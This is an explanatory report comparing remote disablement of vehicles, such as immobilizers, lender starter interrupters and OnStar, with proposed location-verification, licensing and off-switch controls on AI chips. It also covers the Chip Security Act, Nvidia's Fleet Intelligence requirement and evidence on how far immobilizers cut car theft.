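# Lessons from remote vehicle disablement for hardware controls on AI chips

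## What does it mean to disable a vehicle or a chip from a distance?

Remote disablement is the ability to stop a machine from working without being next to it. It has been used on vehicles for more than two decades. Lenders use it to make borrowers pay, carmakers sell it as protection against theft, and police use it to end chases. Researchers and legislators now propose related controls for AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems, mainly because many of these chips reach countries despite US restrictions on selling them there.

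Every such arrangement has a controller, who can issue the command or permission that decides whether the device works, and a holder, who has the device, whether as owner, borrower, tenant or smuggler. A driver with the only key to her own car is both, but disputes begin when the controller and the holder are different people.

### Immobilizers, interrupters and connected products

An immobilizer stops an engine from starting unless the right key or code is present. The Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 82/00)* (2006) requires one in the classes of vehicle it covers, "to prevent the vehicle being driven away powered by its own engine". An immobilizer does not stop a thief from towing the car. UNECE's *Regulation No 116* (2012), the United Nations rules on protecting vehicles against unauthorised use, has a separate part for immobilizers. Its general requirements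 for anti-theft locks suggest what regulators expect from such equipment. The driver must be able to release the lock with a single key, an electronic lock must have at least 50,000 possible codes, and a thief with cheap, easily hidden tools must not be able to defeat the lock quickly without drawing attention. The design must also rule out accidental failure while the engine is running.

With an immobilizer, the owner is the controller because the owner has the key. A thief may become the holder of the car but cannot start it. Strictly speaking, this is not remote disablement, because no outside party sends the immobilizer a signal or can turn it against the owner.

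A starter interrupter also keeps the engine from starting, but a lender or dealer requires it as a condition of the loan. Atta-Krah (2016), in *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*, describes two components, a unit in the dashboard and a separate remote control for the borrower. The unit flashes and beeps as the payment date approaches. Some models include satellite positioning so the lender can find and repossess the car. In the Nevada Revised Statutes, *"Starter interruption technology" defined* (2017) also covers devices that only make the noise.

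Tom Hudson, a lawyer who edits a monthly review of car finance law, first heard of interrupters in 1997, according to an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH. The main users then were "buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell older cars to people with poor credit and lend them the money. By 2014 about two million vehicles had an interrupter. The lender is the controller and the borrower is the holder. The lender uses the device against the borrower, who has usually bought the car and drives it every day. Wisconsin's financial regulator objected to this split, GBH reported, because it leaves borrowers responsible for a vehicle they do not control. The driver of a disabled car cannot move it, even if it is blocking a driveway or collecting parking tickets.

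The owner's immobilizer and the lender's interrupter use similar parts, and each keeps an engine from starting until it receives a code. They serve opposite sides because the owner has one code and the lender has the other.

The carmaker's connected service is harder to classify. General Motors runs one called OnStar, and GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* describes two ways it can disable a stolen car. Remote Ignition Block keeps the engine from restarting once it has been turned off. Stolen Vehicle Slowdown gradually stops a moving car during a police pursuit. The notice *Remote Ignition Block and Stolen Vehicle Slowdown*, on a website for police officers, gives the order of events. The subscriber reports the theft to the police and asks OnStar for help. OnStar finds the car by satellite, gives the police its position and sends the signal that blocks the ignition. If the car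 is moving and conditions are safe, the police can then ask for the slowdown. According to GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*, the police direct the ignition block as well.

The owner requests the recovery, the police direct it, and the company sends the signal. Since only the company can issue the command, it is the controller, and the thief is the holder. But before the theft, the owner was the holder, and the car had the same equipment. GM's procedure is what limits the use of this power to thieves. GM will not start the recovery until the owner has filed a police report, and it gives the car's location only to the police, not to the owner. Another company or government could use the same hardware under a different procedure.

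A car with such a service is one example of a tethered device, a product that stays connected after sale to its maker or seller, who can change or disable it. American rent-to-own shops have also supplied computers with software that let the shop disable the machine if the customer fell behind on the rent. The shop was the controller, the customer was the holder, and the software worked against the customer. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged several of these companies with using the software to spy on customers.

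### Command shutdown and expiring permission

Designs also differ in what happens when the controller does nothing. In a command shutdown, the device works until the controller tells it to stop. OnStar's ignition block works this way, so the car starts as usual if no signal arrives. In a design with expiring permission, the device stops working unless the controller keeps renewing its permission.

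One common type of starter interrupter, described by Atta-Krah, uses the second arrangement. When the borrower makes a payment, the lender records it on the device manufacturer's website, which generates a code unique to that payment. The lender gives the code to the borrower, who enters it on the remote control, so the lender doesn't need to send anything to the car. The car will then start until the next payment is due, after which it needs a new code. There is usually also an emergency code that lets the car start for a limited time, typically 24 hours.

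With other interrupters, the lender sends a command to switch off the ignition when a payment is late. The term "starter interrupter" therefore covers devices that have the same purpose but different designs.

The most important practical difference between the two designs is what happens when a message is lost. A lost command leaves a stolen car running, while a lost permission strands a borrower who has paid. A holder can try to escape a command by cutting the device off from its controller, but a device with expiring permission will stop if it is cut off. A command can take effect within moments, whereas a permission already granted has to run out first, so a lender who relies on codes must wait for the due date. Someone also has to decide to send a command, and an investigator can trace that act to a person. Under expiring permission, a device can stop without anyone deciding to disable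 it, for example if the controller goes bankrupt or closes its office for a week.

Offline licensing, a proposal for AI chips, works like the interrupter with payment codes. In the version described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a regulator signs a small file that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work. The chip counts down as it runs and halts at zero unless it has another licence. The licence can be sent by email or through a web portal, so the chip never has to connect to the internet, much as the borrower's car never has to receive a signal. One difference is that the chip's licence runs out with use, whereas the interrupter's permission expires on a set date. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight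 days, close to the interval between weekly car payments.

A regulator would stop the chips by issuing no more licences, not by sending a command, and each chip would halt when its allowance ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes measuring the allowance in arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, and describes the result as "a controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies.

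### AI chips, export controls and diversion

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade processors designed for AI. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and which turned out to suit the calculations behind modern AI. Developers train a large system by running an enormous number of these calculations over a body of data, on thousands of linked chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what the leading developers use.

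Training AI requires data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Sastry and colleagues add that officials can detect large collections of chips by the power and buildings they need, that computing power is easy to measure, and that a few companies dominate several steps of chip production. O'Gara and colleagues note that the relevant chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and argue from this that rules aimed at them need hardly affect other uses of computers.

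These properties make AI chips an attractive target for export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the purpose as limiting the computing power that companies based in China can obtain for advanced military and civilian AI. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, writes that states want to keep a lead in the most powerful chips for geopolitical advantage. The official reason is national security, which BIS (2026) cited again when it announced a rule on data centres outside China that give Chinese companies remote access to restricted chips. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

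Diversion means moving exported chips to a place or user that export rules do not allow. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that diversion is fairly easy. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, out of reach of American police. The designers often do not sell to the final user, so a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to send it elsewhere. Kondi traces diversion routes through Chinese universities and traders in Southeast Asia. The November rule now requires licences to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau cited the risk of diversion.

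Nobody knows how many advanced chips smugglers have brought into China. One estimate in Tavenner's interview is more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum, but any estimate of the total depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

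Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. It may be as simple as an inspector with a list. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) rates ping-based verification as the most practical version. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the time the signed answer takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be. These methods do not disable the chip, but CSET expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. The clause of the pending Chip Security Act quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise calls for a way to verify illegal diversion and does not mention shutdown.

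In car finance, the power to locate a car has long been separate from the power to disable it. An interrupter without satellite positioning lets a lender disable a car but not locate it, while a plain tracker only locates it. The California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015), a bill on dealers who lend to their own customers, sets separate conditions for each power. A dealer may track the car only with the buyer's written consent and for one of a few listed purposes. To disable it, the dealer must have told the buyer in writing at the sale about the device and the warnings that will come before a shutdown.

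Chip designers could also combine location verification with remote disablement. O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that would work out their own location and restrict themselves in a forbidden country, and regulators who would deactivate chips found there. The link could be looser with offline licensing, where Petrie notes that an inspector who found chips missing could have their licences stopped. Combining the two powers makes a mistake more harmful. A false alarm from location verification alone leads to a phone call or an inspection, but if the same alarm triggers a shutdown, a law-abiding data centre loses the use of its computers. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia can stay where its papers place it while working for a customer in China, a gap the November rule tries to close by other means.

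### Six tests

Six tests help to decide whether anyone should have the power to disable a car or a chip remotely. One is effectiveness. An immobilizer has to reduce theft and a chip control has to reduce diversion, even after thieves and smugglers adapt. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling, but he told Tavenner that how much is "unknowable".

Error means disabling a device whose holder has done nothing wrong, such as the car of a borrower who paid on time. The rate of mistakes matters, as does the time it takes to get the device working again. The California bill's emergency start, which lasts at least 24 hours, is one remedy.

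Security can fail because an outsider seizes the controller's power or because the holder of the vehicle or chip escapes it. O'Gara and colleagues want chip controls that could resist well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Such controls would not stop a lender, a manufacturer's employee or a government from abusing the power, because they already have access to it. Preventing that abuse depends on who can give the order and whether anyone else can see that they gave it.

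Legitimacy depends on the law or contract that grants the power, who decides when to use it, whether the holder knew of it and agreed, and whether there is somewhere to complain. Petrie thinks that chip makers probably should not decide on licences, because refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity. The last test is whether the buyer trusts the controller. A buyer who doesn't may refuse the equipment even if it passes the other five tests. A company that fills a data centre with chips has to judge what the controller will do for as long as the company owns them, possibly under a future government.

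## How would the proposed chip controls work, and which are in use?

The controls now in use on AI chips help officials and sellers locate the chips. Designs that would let a regulator stop a chip have been proposed but not built, and the bill closest to passing in Congress does not call for them.

The simplest control in use is a tracking device. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had put trackers in shipments of servers they thought likely to end up in China (cited in SiliconANGLE, *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments*, 2025). Investigators can use a tracker to trace a smuggling route and build a case, but they have to pick the right shipment before it leaves. Location verification would work on whole classes of chips for years after the sale.

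### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Ping-based location verification relies on timing instead. It needs "landmark" servers in data centres around the world, as outlined in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. It also needs attestation, a chip's ability to prove its identity with a signature. Advanced chips already have this, according to Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

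In a typical check, the landmark sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh number rules out a reply that someone prepared earlier. The landmark also records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has travelled both ways, so

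greatest possible distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, buys chips on the condition that they stay there, and the nearest landmark is across the strait in Singapore. If a chip replies in 10 ms, it could be in Johor, in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, and this check alone can't show which. But it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. It can't be on the Chinese mainland either.

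A signal needs only a fraction of a millisecond to get from Singapore to Johor and back. Real replies take longer because cables do not run straight, network equipment holds messages in queues and the chip needs time to sign. All of this makes the chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay too, but has no way to take it away, because the reply would have to beat the speed of light. (Light is faster in air than in glass, at about 300 km per millisecond. A very cautious regulator would therefore read 10 ms as 1,500 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.)

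So a slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the chip in the example takes 30 ms to reply, it could be up to 3,000 km away. That range includes Hong Kong, but the chip may well be in Johor on a busy network. The operator can ping it again, and a single fast reply shows that the chip is nearby that day, regardless of earlier slow replies. An inspector should visit if a chip never replies quickly or never replies at all. A chip that doesn't reply could be in Shenzhen, switched off, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet.

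The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is within about 150 km of China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in about 1.5 ms to rule out a move across the border. Landmarks in such places have to be very close to the chips. A second landmark in another city also helps, because the chip must lie inside both circles.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, rates delay-based location checks as much less precise than satellite positioning but precise enough for export controls. It also describes a software-only version as feasible and relatively cheap. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, the Heritage Foundation reports, so this control does not have to wait for new hardware. The landmark receives neither the chip's exact address nor any information about the data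 the chip is processing, according to Transformer.

The method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract the key, and the landmark could then no longer be sure that the reply came from that chip. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

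An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive check, in which neighbouring machines repeatedly confirm to one another that they are still together. This doesn't reveal their exact location, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to evade it.

### Licences and off-switches

Offline licensing halts a chip when the allowance in its signed licence runs out. Petrie's 2024 design was meant to work on chips that customers already had. The manufacturer would issue new firmware, the low-level software a chip loads when it starts, that would block computation without a licence. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thought the job would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware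 would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

The chip must already be able to reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed and refuse to revert to an older version that lacks the licensing check. It also needs a little memory that the owner cannot rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that the chip has all of this, but Petrie could not establish how much of the protected memory was free.

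The amount of free memory affects how quickly a regulator could stop a chip. Petrie guessed that a chip would have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits needs licences that last about 18 days each to cover five years, more than twice as long as the licence in his example. With 20 bits, each licence must last three months. A regulator who stopped issuing licences would have to wait that long for the chips to halt, or longer if owners had saved up unused licences. To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. He suggests that chips with no suitable memory request permission each time they start.

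The design still has several problems. An attacker with the right equipment could physically tamper with a chip, though Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Switching a chip off wastes the rest of its current licence. Owners also need a reason to install the firmware, and Petrie suggests a legal duty, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would have little effect on smugglers, who already do without the warranty and the approvals. The design would therefore work better for chips shipped with the firmware installed than for those already in China. Petrie hopes that manufacturers would accept the design in exchange for permission to sell to customers whom the export rules now exclude.

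*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would protect chips better but could not be added to existing ones. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread throughout the chip. Each would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and each would need its own permission. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

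When the chip is turned on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number, which goes to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and subtracts one for each operation it performs. It stops when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

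Petrie chose expiring permission because no "off" signal can reliably reach a stolen chip that is shielded and disconnected. But this makes every lawful chip depend on the authoriser too. In one calculation, he assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The authoriser would then have to issue two billion correct licences a day, all on time. A power cut would reset every block in a data centre to zero, and no chip there could work until new licences arrived.

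Petrie would handle lost connections by issuing licences that last for days and keeping satellite links or hand-carried storage devices in reserve. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again, so he wants backups in several places. One of his security goals is to prevent outsiders from using the blocks to shut down lawful users. The main threat he considers is a secret private project with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Withstanding a state is a more ambitious aim.

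This design needs new chips, and in 2024 Petrie estimated that a hardware version was two to four years away. He does not settle who would decide which chips may run, and mentions only national regulators and groups of countries under a treaty as candidates. He is also unsure how long any one kind of cryptography will stay secure, since quantum computers might break common signature schemes, so he wants several different kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

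O'Gara and colleagues mention a chip that restricts itself by region. This approach, called region locking or geofencing, is less fully worked out than Petrie's licences. The chip would need location data from a source that its holder cannot fake, and satellite signals can be faked. A ping does not help directly either, because the landmark takes the measurement and the chip does not receive the result. The landmark could send a signed confirmation after each successful check, and the chip could halt if no confirmation arrived. That might need only firmware, but it would amount to an expiring permission with a location test, and a slow network could shut down a data centre that had followed the rules.

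### How CSET compared the ways of finding a chip

The fullest comparison of location methods is a September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared inspections in person, by mail and by video; inventory management tools; and geolocation using satellite positioning, pings, or estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

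Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the result is unlikely to depend on one favourable assumption. But it comes from a simulation, and the number of smugglers a working system would catch depends on how they react to it. The researchers also expect pings to scale better as the number of chips grows.

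CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than the early IAPS estimate, probably because IAPS was pricing a piece of software, while CSET includes landmark servers, reporting servers and inspectors who travel to data centres.

The researchers conclude that their preferred method would improve enforcement, but that it also has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no system will stop all smuggling, and that the point is to detect and break up large rings. BIS already uses trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. Ping results would add to these and might help the bureau write more targeted rules.

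CSET recommends that each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that the industry can develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or continue to let companies choose. Only two methods now meet CSET's criteria, so companies would have few options at first.

CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a body, every reseller in the chain could leave the reporting to the next one. The landmark and reporting servers should belong to a third party certified by BIS, because a company that profits from selling chips has a conflict of interest when it checks on its customers.

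### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, sponsored the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His seven original cosponsors included the Democrat Bill Foster, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The bill has since become more detailed and more flexible.

The first version of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defines "chip security mechanism" so broadly that it could cover almost any software, hardware or physical security measure. An August 2025 version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip went abroad. By March 2026, the wording quoted by Rehman called for "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable".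 A company can meet that requirement without using signal timing to locate the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

In late June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Secretary would start studying possible mechanisms on the day the bill became law and report to Congress within 210 days. Draft rules would follow within 270 days, and the requirement itself within a year. The requirement would cover AI chips for data centres, and products containing them, when a company exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would not apply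 to chips in the United States, ordinary central processors or equipment that mainly routes network traffic.

The Secretary could accept a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Alternatively, an American company, its subsidiary or another body trusted by the Secretary could periodically state that all its chips are accounted for and still under its control. The Secretary could also accept ping-based verification through a trusted landmark, or any other mechanism that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The requirement could vary by region and company, so a large American cloud provider might only have to sign a periodic statement, while a small foreign company might have to answer pings.

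Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. A data centre that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors visit at random or at very short notice for this reason. The objection seems sound, though Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rules, since nothing in the text would prevent it.

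The June version also gives Commerce more discretion than the March version. It replaces "to the maximum extent practicable" with a duty to act to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations. The Secretary could waive the requirements altogether after deciding, among other things, that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

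In other respects the bill gives the government considerable power. The Secretary could keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards them. This would give the government much of the central record that CSET recommends. The rules could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This delay would protect an honest data centre with a bad connection. Exporters might also benefit, because the Secretary would have to consider recommending more flexible rules on where companies could send chips with these mechanisms.

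The June text does not explicitly give the government power to shut down a chip. Under its rules of construction, the text does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

The Huizenga text does not require kill switches, but it does not prohibit them either. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, maintains that the bill explicitly forbids them. The text would also have the Secretary consider enhanced mechanisms within two years, and then yearly for three years. The review must examine methods of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and the Secretary could then require suitable enhancements. An official who wanted a shutdown feature would probably look to this provision for authority.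 Opponents of such a feature could reply that every mechanism the bill lists is a way of locating a chip, and that Congress specifically said it was not requiring kill switches. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that bars the Secretary from requiring them.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the defence bill, over Beijing's objections, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political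 Wire, 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence package, and its text was expected within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's June text, including in the list of mechanisms and the sentence about kill switches. The AI Overwatch Act, the best known of the accompanying measures, would stop Nvidia and others from selling their most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months, but it would not add any controls to the chips themselves.

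### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, however, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do what the bill would require. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Newsroom America also reported the interview, in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), as did other outlets. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his word alone does not prove much.

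The disagreement is partly about what "feasible" means. The H100 demonstrations show that timing a signed reply from a single chip is feasible, but doing it for a very large number of chips with many owners is harder. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, because chips sit inside devices inside servers, often in opaque layers of infrastructure, and a location means little without context. The layers matter less for a ping, which measures the distance to the chip regardless of the hardware around it. But that distance is useful only to someone who knows where the chip should be, and after a few resales perhaps nobody does. CSET's proposal for a single responsible body addresses that problem.

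A system that is practical to run could still fail against a determined smuggler or create new security holes, as critics of the bill fear. Foster's account does not help with either question, because Nvidia's reported reply concerned only whether it could build the mechanism.

### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began to require something close to what its trade association had called potentially infeasible. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free software for monitoring chips in data centres. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the software was optional at first and was already drawing questions about chip tracking in October, when *MIT Technology Review* asked Nvidia about it.

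Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says it aims to help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This requirement may have followed an intermediate step, in which cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

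The software uses server telemetry (data a machine reports about its own condition) and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because a working commercial product already uses timing, the general claim that location checks are infeasible is hard to maintain.

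NVIDIA announced the requirement as part of a wider expansion of its national security and export control programmes. According to Martin, the company will apply the government's new rules on remote access to its chip servers worldwide and set up a team for national security and global intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that it will also have a new compliance chief, who will answer to both its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. Huang was due to appear before Congress soon afterwards, so the company had a political reason to act when it did.

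The system is still small. One leading AI developer may use 100,000 chips, and the estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number. The requirement falls on companies that deal openly with Nvidia. If a neocloud enrolled its chips and then sold them to China, the chips would stop reporting or reply too slowly, which would give Nvidia a lead. The system would not detect a smuggler who bought through a reseller and never installed the software.

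Nvidia is roughly like a car lender that installs a tracker that can't disable the car. It can look for the chip, but its software is for monitoring, and the company publicly rejects kill switches. It puts commercial pressure on customers, since a neocloud that refuses the software risks losing its supply of chips. Nvidia is also checking on its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid by having a certified third party run the servers. If the Chip Security Act passes in something like its June form, the Commerce Department will have to decide whether a check run by the seller counts under the law.

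## Have immobilizers and remote locks reduced theft and default?

Immobilizers have cut car theft substantially, and in one well-designed trial a remote lock made borrowers much more likely to repay. The evidence on cars that lenders can disable remotely is far weaker. Nobody has yet measured how any chip control affects smuggling, so the best available guide is to ask why the vehicle controls worked and whether the same reasons apply to chips.

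### The European immobilizer mandate

From October 1998, every new car sold in the European Union had to have an electronic immobilizer. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this rule to measure the device's effect in the Netherlands.

A simple comparison of cars with and without immobilizers would be misleading. Owners who choose to buy one may live where theft is common, and cars with the device are also newer, which affects their risk of theft. The mandate avoids these problems because it applied to cars based on when they were made, not how likely thieves were to take them. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998. Manufacturers also switched at different times. The device became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995, but on the Ford Escort only in 1998.

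The economists had records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, and they studied 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the Mercedes E-class. For each model, age and calendar year, they divided the number of thefts by the number of cars on the road. They then estimated

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobilizer) + effects of calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture + error

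Here β is the effect of the immobilizer. The other terms account for influences like a national crime wave or a car model that thieves target more than others.

*The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the working paper, reports a net fall in theft of 40%, which is the best figure to use. In the working paper, theft was 51% lower for cars with immobilizers, while theft of older cars without them rose by 30% once the protected cars were on the market, though this second estimate is imprecise. The net fall was 37%. The working paper gives these three figures as 72%, 26% and 46%, but those are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls when read as percentages.

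Some thieves switched to older cars without immobilizers. They could recognise these cars easily, because Dutch number plates show a car's age and some discontinued models, such as the Peugeot 205, never had an immobilizer as standard. This displacement shrinks as owners scrap old cars, but replacing nearly all of them takes about 25 years. Thieves do not seem to have switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was falling too.

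The immobilizer mandate cost less than the thefts it prevented. An immobilizer cost about €50, and it took 34 of them, costing €1,700 in total, to prevent one theft. Estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society ranged from about €5,000 to €12,000.

The device helped least with executive cars, which had the highest theft rate to begin with, about four times that of city cars. Theft fell by only about 15% for executive cars, compared with about half for the two cheapest classes. The 15% fall is too small to distinguish from chance, and the estimate is rough because the sample had just two executive models.

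The result for executive cars probably differs from the average because different people steal them. Police investigators thought the immobilizer mainly deterred joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. A professional could steal the key from a house, a showroom or a changing room, or take the car away on a truck. The device remained about equally effective for ten years, until thieves found an electronic way around it. For chips, the result for executive cars is probably a better guide than the average, because a smuggler is more like a professional car thief than a joyrider.

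### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

Immobilizers spread more slowly in the United States, which did not require them. By 2010 about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90% of Dutch cars. Immobilizers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for other manufacturers, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software upgrade* (2025), an analysis of American insurance claims.

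For years this made little difference, and the two makes had theft rates close to the national average. The rates began to climb in mid-2020, partly because videos on social media showed how to steal the cars. In some months at the 2023 peak, the most vulnerable cars had more than 37 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year), compared with an average below three for all makes. A weakness that few thieves know about can evidently stay harmless for a long time and then cause heavy losses within months.

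In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software upgrade that allows the car to start only with a key in the ignition. It works only if the driver locks the doors with the key fob. Upgraded cars also get a window sticker to deter thieves. The institute compared upgraded cars with other eligible cars over 2023 and 2024, adjusting for differences such as model, location and driver. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. But they had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged them before finding out they would not start.

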